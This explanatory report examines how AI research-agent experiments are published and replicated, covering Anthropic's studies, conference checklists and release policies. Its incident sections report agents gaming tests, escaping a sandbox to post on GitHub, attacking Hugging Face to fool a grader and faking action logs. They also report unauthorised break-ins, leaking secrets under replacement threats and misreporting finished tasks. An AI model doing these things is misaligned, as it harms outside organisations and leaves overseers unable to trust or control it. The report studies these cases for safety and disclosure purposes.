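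The 28 researchers who took part across the study each had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so it is higher partly by chance. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

The remedies may also have side effects that the study was too small to rule out. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But each test had only a few hundred questions, so the check could miss a fall of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Anyone applying these methods to a model for customers would need to run larger tests first.

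Anthropic also tried the approach on an early version of Opus 4.8, using the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher. Sonnet 5 brought the early version's safety score to 65% in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Outsiders can't repeat this experiment because they don't have the early version. For people worried about acceleration, this is the study's most significant result, because it suggests that the published harness could help a leading laboratory with one step in building a commercial model.

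#### Thirty-nine attempts to cheat

The monitor found cheating attempts in 39 of the 1,601 records, or 2.4%. Chen and colleagues sorted them by what the agent was trying to achieve, and some fit more than one description:

| What the agent was trying to get | Attempts |
|---|---|
| A higher score by luck, with no better method | 26 |
| A model trained on an imitation of the test | 10 |
| Approval for a plan that the rules forbade | 8 |

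Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and that was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. None is among the methods the study reports as its best.

The true rate of cheating could be higher than 2.4%. Opus 4.8 did the research, looked for cheating and reviewed the suspicious cases, so it might miss the same things in both roles. If it caught only half of the attempts, the real rate would be about 5%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models. Anyone who repeats the work with a different agent can't assume that the cheating rate or the monitor's success will be the same.

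It's impossible to tell how much the new controls reduced cheating, because the April study has no comparable rate and the tasks and model had also changed.

### Who bears the damage

The packages with the highest running costs don't always have the strictest controls, and the cheapest of the three from 2026 has the weakest.

| Package | Approximate cost | Limits that come with it | What went wrong | Who could be harmed |
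|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | $15 per paper | Advice to use a sandbox and restrict internet access | Endless relaunching; attempt to extend a time limit | The user |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | $22,000 per two-week run | Sandbox, time limits and a warning about untrusted code | Perfect score from a disabled check | The user, and readers if nobody notices |
| Autoresearch | $16 per night, plus model fees | Five-minute experiments; rules mostly in prose | Crashes; four hours with the wrong setting | The user, and readers who trust the log |
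| Anthropic, April | $18,000 for 800 agent-hours | Container and separate scoring server, but also an unisolated mode | Recovered test answers; models chosen by luck | The user, and readers if nobody notices |
| Anthropic, August | About $1,200 per problem, plus scoring | 48-hour limit, code monitor and separate user account | 39 detected attempts to cheat | The user, and readers or customers if nobody notices |

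Crashed experiments and wasted GPU time harm only the person running the experiment. Endless relaunching also harms only that person if they own the computer, but on a university's shared machines it could take computing power away from everyone else. The linter bug cost its user about $8, but would cost far more on a large cluster. The O'Reilly article gives the example of SkyPilot, which ran 910 autoresearch experiments on 16 GPUs.

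Gaming the score harms only the user if the user catches it before the result is published. After publication, other researchers may spend money trying to build on the result. A false result about safety could do more damage, because a company might think it had fixed a problem and release the model.

Some other long agent runs have damaged outsiders' computers, but none of the failures in the table did, partly because of where the experiments took place. When agents in the April study recovered hidden answers, the scoring server belonged to the study's own team. An agent that did the same to another organisation's server would be taking data it had deliberately withheld.

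People who adapt a package to optimise a different metric can also involve outsiders in the experiment. VentureBeat describes a version of the autoresearch loop by Eric Siu, the founder of an advertising agency. Instead of training code, his agent changes a web page, advertisement or sales email, sends it out and counts the favourable replies. He expects marketing teams to run more than 36,500 experiments a year, up from about 30. The agent can discard a bad sales email only after people have received it, whereas a bad change to `train.py` just wastes five minutes of GPU time.

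## Incidents in long agent runs and what they imply for repeating them

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed long runs in which agents had affected people outside the company running them. Most of these agents were being tested on their hacking ability, but one was doing much the same work as an autoresearch agent.

### A result posted to GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident with an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. One of its tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to lower the learning rate during training. Its operators had told it to post results only on Slack, but it followed the contest's public instructions, which ask for submissions on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way out of its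 sandbox and then posted its result on GitHub.

OpenAI had assumed that the sandbox would block outside access. Earlier models hadn't got out, but they had also stopped trying sooner, so their failure was weak evidence that the sandbox was secure.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The posting did no obvious damage, but OpenAI could no longer decide whether to publish. A laboratory that wants to withhold a recipe also has to stop its agents from releasing it.

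OpenAI paused internal use of the model and restored it after adding a monitor that follows a whole run and can interrupt it. The company has not named the model or explained how it got past the sandbox. But part of the cause is known, and it matters for writing replication instructions because an agent may treat directions meant for human contributors as its own orders.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

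The most serious incident began with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must retrieve hidden text by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. On 7 July OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after a security problem, and soon had tens of thousands of agents running. It meant to keep each agent in its own sandbox, with no internet access and no contact with the others. OpenAI had checked the sandbox, but the agents shared a service for installing software, which they used to exchange messages and reach the internet.

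Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused accounts and software belonging to customers of two other companies.

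Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the agents' improvised message board but advised that the test could continue.

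#### What drove the agents

No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 are probably impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the discussion.

Published replication instructions also contributed. Once online, some agents read ExploitGym's paper and code, from which they could work out the hidden text without solving the task. They also learned from the paper that a second check tested whether an agent had used the intended flaw. Much of the attack on Hugging Face was a search for clues about how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

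The tests ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran in a product harness with the standard prompt. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

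#### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI described the attack in detail after reporting the software flaws to the vendor. It was less open about the model that did most of the damage. It has not released the model or fully explained its training, and it redacted part of what the outside investigators wrote on the subject. The investigators could publish only 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report to OpenAI had more than 100. They also couldn't run the model, because OpenAI had closed off access to it.

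Wijk and colleagues agreed to let OpenAI remove anything non-public. They write that, except where they noted it, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. But their agreement excluded the safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigations to also cover how such behaviour arises. OpenAI reports that cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the model, but outsiders can't check this.

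The investigators considered their access a good precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* disagreed and wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Such a body could at least have chosen its own questions.

Even with good access, the investigators found the records hard to use. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They spent roughly $400,000 in model credits on analysis and used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for much of the reading. At least 96 transcripts contained faked records of an agent's actions, though all the fakes the investigators found were small trials. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors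 rely on, so the two accounts may refer to different logs.

### Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems, at three organisations.

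Anthropic's prompt had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, had left the connection open, so Claude didn't have to break out of the environment to reach the internet.

| Model | What it did to outsiders | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took credentials and reached a company database with several hundred rows of live data | Continued |
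| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, then used a security company's credentials | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
| Unnamed research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually stopped |

The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. The earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic didn't find any of the three until late July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything.

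Anthropic had left its usual filters and monitoring off to measure what the models could do, but the models still had their safety training. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. That distinction may matter for training the next Claude, but somebody repeating an experiment still has reason to worry, because people new to a harness are especially likely to configure it wrongly.

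To protect the victims, Anthropic withheld their names and nearly all the transcripts, though it promised to release one with light redactions. It also didn't report how often it ran each of the faulty tests. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but four of the six came from a single test, in which the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anyone who repeated that test with an open connection might see a break-in far more often.

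### Two studies that cost little to repeat

Outsiders can't rerun these incidents, because they lack the unreleased models or the exact tests. Two smaller studies used agents that people can rent or download.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make six live agents misbehave. The agents ran in OpenClaw on separate rented machines, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. They had email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted command-line access. The machines were cheap, so repeating the study would mainly require participants' time.

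The team wrote up eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed private information and sometimes reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished. In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its email program and lost access to its owner's mail. Another failure occurred without an attacker, when an agent kept answering the same emails because nobody had told it when to stop.

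Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not estimate how often failures occur. They also did not follow OpenClaw's security advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent, so their results apply best to careless set-ups. Because their agents, unlike OpenAI's, mostly waited for instructions, the study is weaker evidence about what an agent does when left alone for days.

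In November 2026, the American company AE Studio tested whether coding agents would give up a secret to get help with a task. According to TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys*, the agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while keeping an access token secret. They could visit a forum where 24 other agents had the solution, but to join they had to hand over the token and run an unknown script.

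| | Forum shared with other agents (181 trials) | Ordinary forum |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked the token | 15% | 2% |
| Ran the script | 24% | 0% |

If the trials were independent, the true leak rate on the shared forum was probably between 10% and 21%. Threatening agents with replacement raised the share that ran the script from 19% to 34%. Even old messages had some effect. According to a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *AI Agents Security Risk* (2026), agents that found only leftover notes still posted the token in three of 49 trials.

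TechRadar reports that agents disclosed only 8 of 43 leaks without prompting, but disclosed all 43 when asked. (Fifteen percent of 181 is about 27, so the 43 presumably include leaks in other versions of the test.) A user who reads only an agent's final summary would miss most of the leaks.

The results depended heavily on the model. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, though its true compliance rate could still be as high as about 6%. Most of the leaks came from cheaper open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3. Repeating an experiment with a cheaper agent may therefore lead to different behaviour as well as worse results. The finding is also relevant to networks such as Hyperspace's, where autoresearch agents adopt one another's changes.

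### How far the incidents apply to published recipes

Among the July cases, OpenAI's GitHub posting most resembles what might happen with a published package. The agent was tuning a small language model, as autoresearch agents do, and nobody had asked it to attack anything. The incident also did the least harm.

The Hugging Face attack is a poor guide to an overnight run on one GPU. It involved hundreds of cooperating agents with very large budgets, and Wijk and colleagues think a single agent probably couldn't have reached some of the same milestones. Anthropic's incidents are more relevant because each agent worked alone, using basic techniques and a connection that was already open, which an autoresearch agent can also have.

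If people ran each of the roughly 9,600 copies of autoresearch for ten nights, and agents broke into outside systems as often as in Anthropic's records, about four runs would include a break-in. The real number is probably much lower, because Anthropic had told its agents to break into computers, while autoresearch users ask only for a better score. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's analysis, *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, cautions that two companies' disclosures do not establish an industry pattern.

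The implications of the missing safeguards are less clear, because the laboratories had switched them off, whereas an outsider who uses a commercial coding agent normally has them on. However, the 100-fold reduction that OpenAI measured came from its product harness and prompt, and someone who connects the same model to an improvised harness may lose much of that protection. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company monitors the run. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match its agents' abilities soon.

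Outsiders may also have weaker isolation. OpenAI's agents had to get past a sandbox, but a user who starts autoresearch the way its introduction suggests may not have one. OpenAI also had a security team, and its agents were still on the internet for eleven days before the alarm that led to their discovery, so someone who leaves an agent running on a rented GPU while they sleep is unlikely to notice sooner.

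Withholding an ordinary training recipe would do little to prevent such incidents, because the danger comes mainly from the agent's permissions, its internet connection and the lack of a safe way to give up. Hacking tests are different because the recipe itself includes instructions to attack. Anyone who ran such a test with a persistent open-weight model on an ordinary internet-connected computer would recreate most of the conditions behind Anthropic's breaches, and nobody would review the logs afterwards.

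## What conferences require and what laboratories and safety groups release

Anyone who submits a paper to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, must complete a checklist of sixteen questions about it. To create the checklist, the organisers drew on an earlier one for reproducible machine learning, templates for documenting models and datasets, and other conferences' ethics questions (NeurIPS, 2021). Authors therefore address reproducibility and possible harm on the same form.

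### What NeurIPS asks about code, computing power and safeguards

Authors answer each question on the NeurIPS checklist with yes, no or not applicable, and can add a sentence or two of justification. NeurIPS rejects papers that lack a checklist without reviewing them, and publishes the answers with the papers it accepts. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection, and that authors deserve credit for being open about limitations.

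In the NeurIPS checklist, authors state whether outsiders can get the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce the main results. NeurIPS encourages release but doesn't require it. Reviewers can't reject a paper just because the code is missing, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. The guidelines list "no because the code is proprietary" as an acceptable answer. Authors still have to offer some way to check the result, such as a full description of the method or limited access to a model. A laboratory can therefore keep its code private for commercial reasons, for safety reasons or because nobody has cleaned it up, and readers of the checklist may not learn which reason applies.

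Authors should state the type of chip, the memory and the running time, and estimate the total computing power used for all the experiments. They should also disclose whether the whole project used more than the paper reports, for example in failed experiments. For a compute-heavy experiment, this disclosure helps readers distinguish the computing power needed to reproduce the result from the additional amount used to find it.

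The safeguards question covers only data and models with a high risk of misuse. Its examples are pretrained language models, image generators and scraped datasets, and the suggested safeguards include usage rules, restricted access and safety filters. A research harness is neither data nor a model, so someone who publishes a harness that has no sandbox and instructs the agent never to stop can truthfully answer that the question does not apply.

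NeurIPS also has a separate, wider question on broader impacts, for which authors should consider harm from misuse and from a technology that works as intended or gives wrong results. But NeurIPS adds that people who develop a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks need not point out that it could help others train deepfake generators faster. Autoresearch is close to being such an algorithm. The example in effect excuses authors from discussing acceleration when their improvement is general.

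NeurIPS also has a code of ethics, under which researchers should consider whether applications of their work could cause serious accidents in the real world and take concrete steps to prevent them. That could cover an agent that leaves its sandbox, though the author would have to think of that risk. The code is more specific about disclosure. It tells authors to supply enough information for others to reproduce their results, and lists code, software versions, weights and settings among the things to make accessible.

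Enforcement is weak for this kind of risk. Reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review, but ethics reviewers only comment, and the programme chairs reject papers on ethical grounds only in extreme cases. Ordinary reviewers don't have to read the supplementary material, where authors put their code. NeurIPS also accepts papers that are already public as preprints, so people may have been downloading a harness for months before an ethics reviewer sees it, and the conference can't recall the code by rejecting the paper.

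### How one paper on research agents answered

In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) trained small language models to do AI research. They had GPT-5 propose 1,000 research topics and turn them into practice tasks, each with a dataset, starting code and a scoring program. Automatic checks left 555 working tasks. GPT-5 then attempted these tasks thousands of times, and Cai and colleagues kept about 17,000 of its better attempts as training data for open-weight Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

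The training raised the models' average scores on a set of 13 research tasks by 6% to 9%. Cai and colleagues also report a 5% improvement in bits per byte over the untrained models on a test based on autoresearch. When they used an open-weight model instead of GPT-5 to attempt the training tasks, the gain on the 13 research tasks fell to about 3%. Someone copying the method could therefore do without GPT-5 for that step, although GPT-5 still generated the training tasks.

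This is plainly research that could make unattended runs cheaper and more capable. Its checklist shows how little that matters to the answers:

| Subject | Answer | What the paper contains |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed to reproduce the main results | Yes | Training settings, rules for selecting attempts, and the main prompts |
| Open code and data | No | No public code or data yet, but one complete practice task with its scoring program |
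| Error bars | No, because repeated training was too expensive | Results from three separate training runs at two model sizes |
| Computing resources | Yes | A settings table with the type of chip, batch sizes and number of steps, but no GPU count or running time |
| Safeguards for risky data or models | Not applicable | A discussion of misuse, and a description of the sandbox |

Cai and colleagues' answer on safeguards reflects a fair reading of the question, since they had not yet released a model or a dataset. But in their appendix, they warn that malicious people could use such agents to build harmful AI systems or find software vulnerabilities. They also describe how they confined the agents to a sandbox without access to the open internet, and they recommend sandboxes and human oversight for future systems. They had considered both misuse and accidents, but the form gave them no reason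 to connect these risks with what they were publishing.

Despite the "no" on code, the paper includes the prompts that make GPT-5 invent topics, find datasets and write tasks. Those prompts and the settings might be enough for somebody with a capable coding agent to build a similar system, though nobody appears to have tried.

Two other answers are doubtful. One justification refers to a GPU count in the table of training settings, but the table doesn't include it, so a reader can't work out the cost of a repeat. The answer on error bars describes repeated training as infeasible, but the appendix reports repeated runs. Cai and colleagues probably added those runs later without revising the form.

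Nobody seems to have counted how often the safeguards answer is "not applicable" for papers about research agents, and one paper can't show how common that is. The outdated entry on error bars suggests that a count would require reading the papers as well as the forms.

### Other conferences

ICML, another large AI conference, based its 2024 guidelines on the 2022 NeurIPS checklist and asked reviewers to consider them. Its 2025 paper template requires a statement on broader impact but supplies a stock sentence for authors who see nothing worth highlighting. ICLR, the third large general AI conference, encouraged authors at its 2026 meeting to add a paragraph on reproducibility and a statement on ethics, but made neither compulsory for every paper. None of these rules requires authors to mention how to contain an agent.

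Conferences on language processing are stricter about honesty. ACL Rolling Review, which runs their peer review, can reject a paper without review if its authors fill in the Responsible NLP checklist misleadingly. The checklist covers data, training, computing use and potential impacts. The organisation announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* that the answers would be published with accepted papers. The threat of rejection might have prevented an outdated answer like the one in *ML-AutoResearch*, but it would not change a truthful "not applicable".

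Researchers who study computer systems go further and test one another's code. At many of their conferences, volunteers try to run what the authors submit, and the organisers award badges that appear on the first page of the paper. Keahey, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Report on Challenges of Practical Reproducibility for Systems and HPC Computer Science*, list five common ones:

- Available: the artifacts are in a permanent public archive.
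- Functional: they run and perform as described.
- Reusable: they are also well documented and easy to adapt.
- Reproduced: an independent team got the central results with them.
- Replicated: an independent team got the results with artifacts of its own.

None of the five ACM badges certifies that an artifact is safe to run. The first rewards public release, so a team that withholds a dangerous harness cannot earn it. The team could still earn the others, because ACM allows authors to show proprietary material to reviewers without publishing it. ACM did not write that rule for dangerous agents, but it would let a conference check a harness that should stay private.

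The volunteers would then be the first outsiders to run it, often from poor directions. Keahey and colleagues, reporting on a 2024 workshop of about 40 people with experience of such reviews, describe artifacts that fail because their authors left out a software version, a setting or an assumption about the hardware, sometimes without realising that it mattered. Reviewers disagree about whether their job includes fixing such problems. A wrong guess wastes a few hours with ordinary software, but a volunteer who guesses wrongly about an unattended agent's network settings could recreate the misconfiguration behind Anthropic's July incidents.

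Hardware is a further obstacle for compute-heavy experiments, because reviewers seldom have access to the newest or largest machines and have to approximate the original set-up on whatever they can get. Keahey and colleagues also doubt that many people reuse the artifacts after a conference checks them. If few do, publishing a large package benefits science less than its supporters assume, and fewer people could have an accident with it.

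### How ARC Evals explained what it withheld

Few organisations have explained in detail why they withheld part of an agent experiment. ARC Evals, which later became METR, did so in 2023, when it published a study of whether language-model agents could independently carry out dangerous tasks such as targeted phishing, and added an account of the risks of its own work.

The first risk was that the study would help people build more capable agents. ARC Evals had some evidence for this, because the programmer behind Auto-GPT, a popular early agent, said he got the idea from a description of the group's earlier tests in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. ARC Evals thought someone would soon have built a similar program anyway, since the developers of LangChain, another tool for building agents, had started independently and earlier. To reduce the risk, ARC Evals removed the complete transcripts of its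 agents' runs and the more detailed accounts of their strengths and weaknesses.

Researchers working on safety tests could ask ARC Evals for the withheld material, and ARC Evals planned to share some of it with laboratories and policymakers. It said it might publish the rest once the risk was clearly minimal or a fuller analysis supported doing so, but set no date.

ARC Evals also worried about acting alone. It guessed that most of the people with a stake in the decision would have approved of fuller publication, but some reviewers of the draft had significant concerns. Its own best guess was that publishing more would reduce risk overall, for reasons Christiano set out in his essay. It still withheld the material, citing the lack of consensus, the lack of public debate and the early stage of its analysis.

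This decision is unusual because the group acted against its own estimate. It makes sense as a guard against the unilateralist's curse, in which the least worried group decides for everyone. But deferring to any worried reviewer gives the most cautious person a veto, and useful material then stays private too. The transcripts would have helped people who wanted to know how such agents fail.

The remaining risks came from the experiments themselves. An agent might deceive or harm someone outside the study, so people supervised every run. They had instructions to stop a run if the agent was about to interact with someone who hadn't consented, or do anything unethical or illegal. In the phishing task, the experimenter played the victim. Supervisors approved every action on the web, although they sometimes allowed several routine steps at once.

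An agent might also have hidden what it was doing from its supervisors. ARC Evals judged that its agents could not do this, but warned that the judgement might not hold for later models. The July 2026 incidents show that it no longer holds. OpenAI was running too many agents for anyone to approve each step, and some of them reached the internet. Anyone who repeats a 2023 experiment with a 2026 model needs new evidence that the supervision is adequate.

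The group, now called METR, has since released much of the kind of material it once removed. *RE-Bench*, its 2024 set of AI research tasks, came with the task environments, data from human experts and records of the agents' attempts. The group can have less control over redactions when it studies somebody else's agents. It chose and explained its own redactions in 2023, whereas OpenAI had much of that choice in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

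METR also keeps some of its test tasks private, because a test score is meaningless if the model has trained on the answers. This concern is separate from misuse and profit, and it applies to many published experiments on agents. A team that withholds test answers for this reason can still release its harness.

### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Laboratories seldom explain their decisions as fully as ARC Evals did, and withholding material can serve both safety and profit. Whether a laboratory lets any outsiders see the material is a useful clue to its motive. A laboratory that fears misuse can show a recipe to a trusted examiner at little risk, but one protecting its lead has reason to show it to as few people as possible. The clue isn't conclusive, since even a trusted examiner might leak the material.

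ARC Evals passes this test because it offered access to safety researchers and the laboratories. Google DeepMind's reported practice looks much more commercial. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had made it harder for its researchers to get approval to publish. Researchers told the newspaper that the company wanted to avoid helping competitors.

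A fixed six-month delay helps a lab stay ahead of rivals, but it is less suited to preventing misuse. A dangerous method will still be dangerous after six months unless someone has used the time to prepare a defence, and outsiders can't prepare for a method they haven't heard about. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for about nine months, but it had announced the model and released smaller versions that people could study.

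In 2025 Anthropic described an "auditing game", in which it trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to discover the objective. Outsiders needed such a model to test their own detection methods, but Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights. As a compromise, it later released an open-source replication built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model.

The hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training, would be of little use to a criminal. The main obstacle to releasing the original model was probably that it was a version of Claude, which Anthropic sells and has to protect from theft. A replication avoids that obstacle and gives outsiders a model whose internals they can inspect. However, a detection method that works on the Llama version might fail on the original, so outsiders can test the method but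 can't confirm Anthropic's own results. Anthropic's automated-research packages are similarly limited because they include the harness but not Claude's weights.

Ai2, the non-profit institute that helped build Grover in 2019, releases far more. It publishes the training data, code and weights for its Olmo language models, including versions saved partway through training. Researchers can use these to trace a model's behaviour back to its data, or study how an ability develops, without paying for a training run. Ai2 does not depend on selling its models, so it gives up less by publishing than OpenAI or Anthropic would. Its models are also less capable than the best commercial ones, which limits what a copier could gain. Ai2 has shown that a laboratory can release a full recipe for a large model, but its example is weak evidence about what would happen if a leading company did the same.

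Companies disclose especially little about the experiments behind their safety claims. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that in most of machine learning, researchers disclose more when a claim matters more, but that the reverse is often true for claims about the safety of leading models. A company might report that its model refuses 94% of harmful requests. To check the figure, an outsider would need the requests, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model, but companies typically withhold the requests. When outside experts test whether a model helps people build weapons, the public usually gets a prose summary without the test procedure.

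Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a transparency index on which AI developers averaged 40 out of 100 in 2025. They are arguing for a change in the rules, and their rating of how reproducible each kind of claim is rests partly on judgement. They also credit Anthropic, which has promised public risk reports with as few redactions as possible and fuller versions for outside reviewers. In one evaluation, Anthropic used a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents so that others could get comparable results.

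Outsiders can't reproduce the main safety claims about Claude Mythos Preview, even though Vishwarupe and colleagues consider it an example of the most cooperative disclosure so far. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model, but key parts of the risk assessment remain redacted and much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's internal methods. Fear of misuse probably explains some of the redactions, because outside reviewers get fuller versions, but the public can't tell how many protect trade secrets.

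### Checking a result without repeating the experiment

Some results need no replication instructions. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it has not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a computer language in which a small program can check every step of an argument. A mathematician can run that program on an ordinary computer, without OpenAI's model, prompts or chips. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without such proofs could contain errors.

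People still have to confirm that the formal statement in a Lean proof means the same as the theorem in the manuscript, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The proof also doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much computing power the work took or how much help the model had. Outsiders can therefore check OpenAI's mathematical claims, but not any claims about the model's ability as a mathematician.

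Most AI experiments produce nothing like a formal proof that others can check, but testing a finished method can cost much less than finding it. In Anthropic's August study, a search on one problem cost around $1,200, while training a model with a single method took about half an hour on one chip. At $3 an hour, an outsider who had the winning method could train with it five times for about $7.50, plus the cost of scoring. This would show whether the method works and how much luck was involved. The outsider would not need the system that found the method, so a laboratory worried about accelerating AI development could publish the method and withhold the system.

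That compromise fails when the recipe is the dangerous part. A reviewer could then work from the paper alone, using a tool like the one that Riehl and colleagues built. Their program turns a paper into a diagram of its data, methods, experiments and results, and a language model rates how fully the text describes each part. A second score measures whether the parts connect, so that every result traces back to some data. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two:

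overall score = √(content score × structure score)

A paper with a content score of 0.9 and a structure score of 0.4 gets 0.6, slightly less than the ordinary average of 0.65, because good descriptions can't fully make up for missing links. The score could alert a reviewer to a missing step, but at 61% accuracy it isn't accurate enough to determine whether a conference accepts a paper. It also doesn't measure whether the results are true, since someone can describe a faulty experiment well.

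Claims about how agents behave are harder to check. If a laboratory reports that its agents cheated in 2.4% of cases, or never tried to leave their sandbox, outsiders can't confirm it from the final product. They need the logs, or enough access to run the agents again. A rerun may also produce different results, because agents vary from one run to the next and companies replace their models. Complete logs are therefore often the best evidence available, but they are also among the first things that laboratories redact.

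## Rules proposed for releasing replication instructions

Conferences let researchers decide which parts of an agent experiment to publish, and laboratories seldom explain what they leave out. Since 2021, several groups have proposed rules that would give part of this decision to others, such as a panel of experts, a company's safety staff or an international body. Other proposals leave the decision to the researchers but delay publication or limit who gets the code. The oldest proposals predate agents that can run experiments for days, so applying them to a research harness requires some interpretation.

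### Panels for risky papers

The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations. It comes from the association of companies and non-profits that Salesforce approached before releasing CTRL in 2019, and it has two recommendations for each of three groups:

- Researchers should state in every paper what it contributes, what harm could follow and how much computing power they used. They should also make a habit of discussing possible harm while the research is under way.
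- Research leaders should review the consequences early, ideally while a team is still choosing its ideas, and should commend staff who point out risks.
- Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers judge how well authors have thought about the consequences. A separate panel should decide what to do about papers that look dangerous.

The computing power figure helps readers reproduce the result and judge the risk of misuse, because it indicates how much copying the experiment would cost. For an unattended run, authors would also need to include the fees for the model that powers the agents. In Anthropic's August study, these fees were roughly four times the cost of renting the chips.

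Under these recommendations, peer reviewers would grade only the quality of the authors' discussion. The panel, with members from several disciplines, would review the papers that are good enough to accept but seem to pose a significant risk. It could ask the authors to redact a section, release the work in stages or give the code only to vetted people. The aim is to publish the paper in some form, though the Partnership on AI doesn't guarantee that.

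There is no fixed test for a significant risk. The Partnership on AI suggests the field could sort research into levels, as biologists do with dangerous organisms, and offers an incomplete list of warning signs. One sign is that a technique makes some activity vastly more scalable, as a harness that runs a hundred experiments overnight does. None of the signs concerns software that its user might fail to contain.

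Authors are supposed to focus on what their own paper makes newly possible. For a small advance, a short statement citing someone else's discussion may be enough. This saves effort, but a package's scientific novelty is a poor guide to its risk. Critics thought autoresearch contained little new, yet people made thousands of copies of it within weeks. The Partnership on AI concedes that a small improvement can push a harmful technology past a tipping point, and would leave such cases to the panel.

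The panel can't rely only on the risks that authors report, because authors would soon learn to report fewer. A frank list of possible misuses could also serve as a plan for a malicious reader. The proposed remedy is to show reviewers the full list and redact parts of it in the published paper.

The main objection is that the rules would add work and delay. Peer reviewers already have too much to do, and many researchers have had bad experiences with slow review boards. The Partnership on AI raises this objection itself and replies that most papers would need little attention, that conferences should redact or delay papers only in rare cases, and that a shared database could help conferences find experts. This reply seems right for the short statements but is less convincing for the panel, which needs people who understand both agents and misuse and probably would not pay them.

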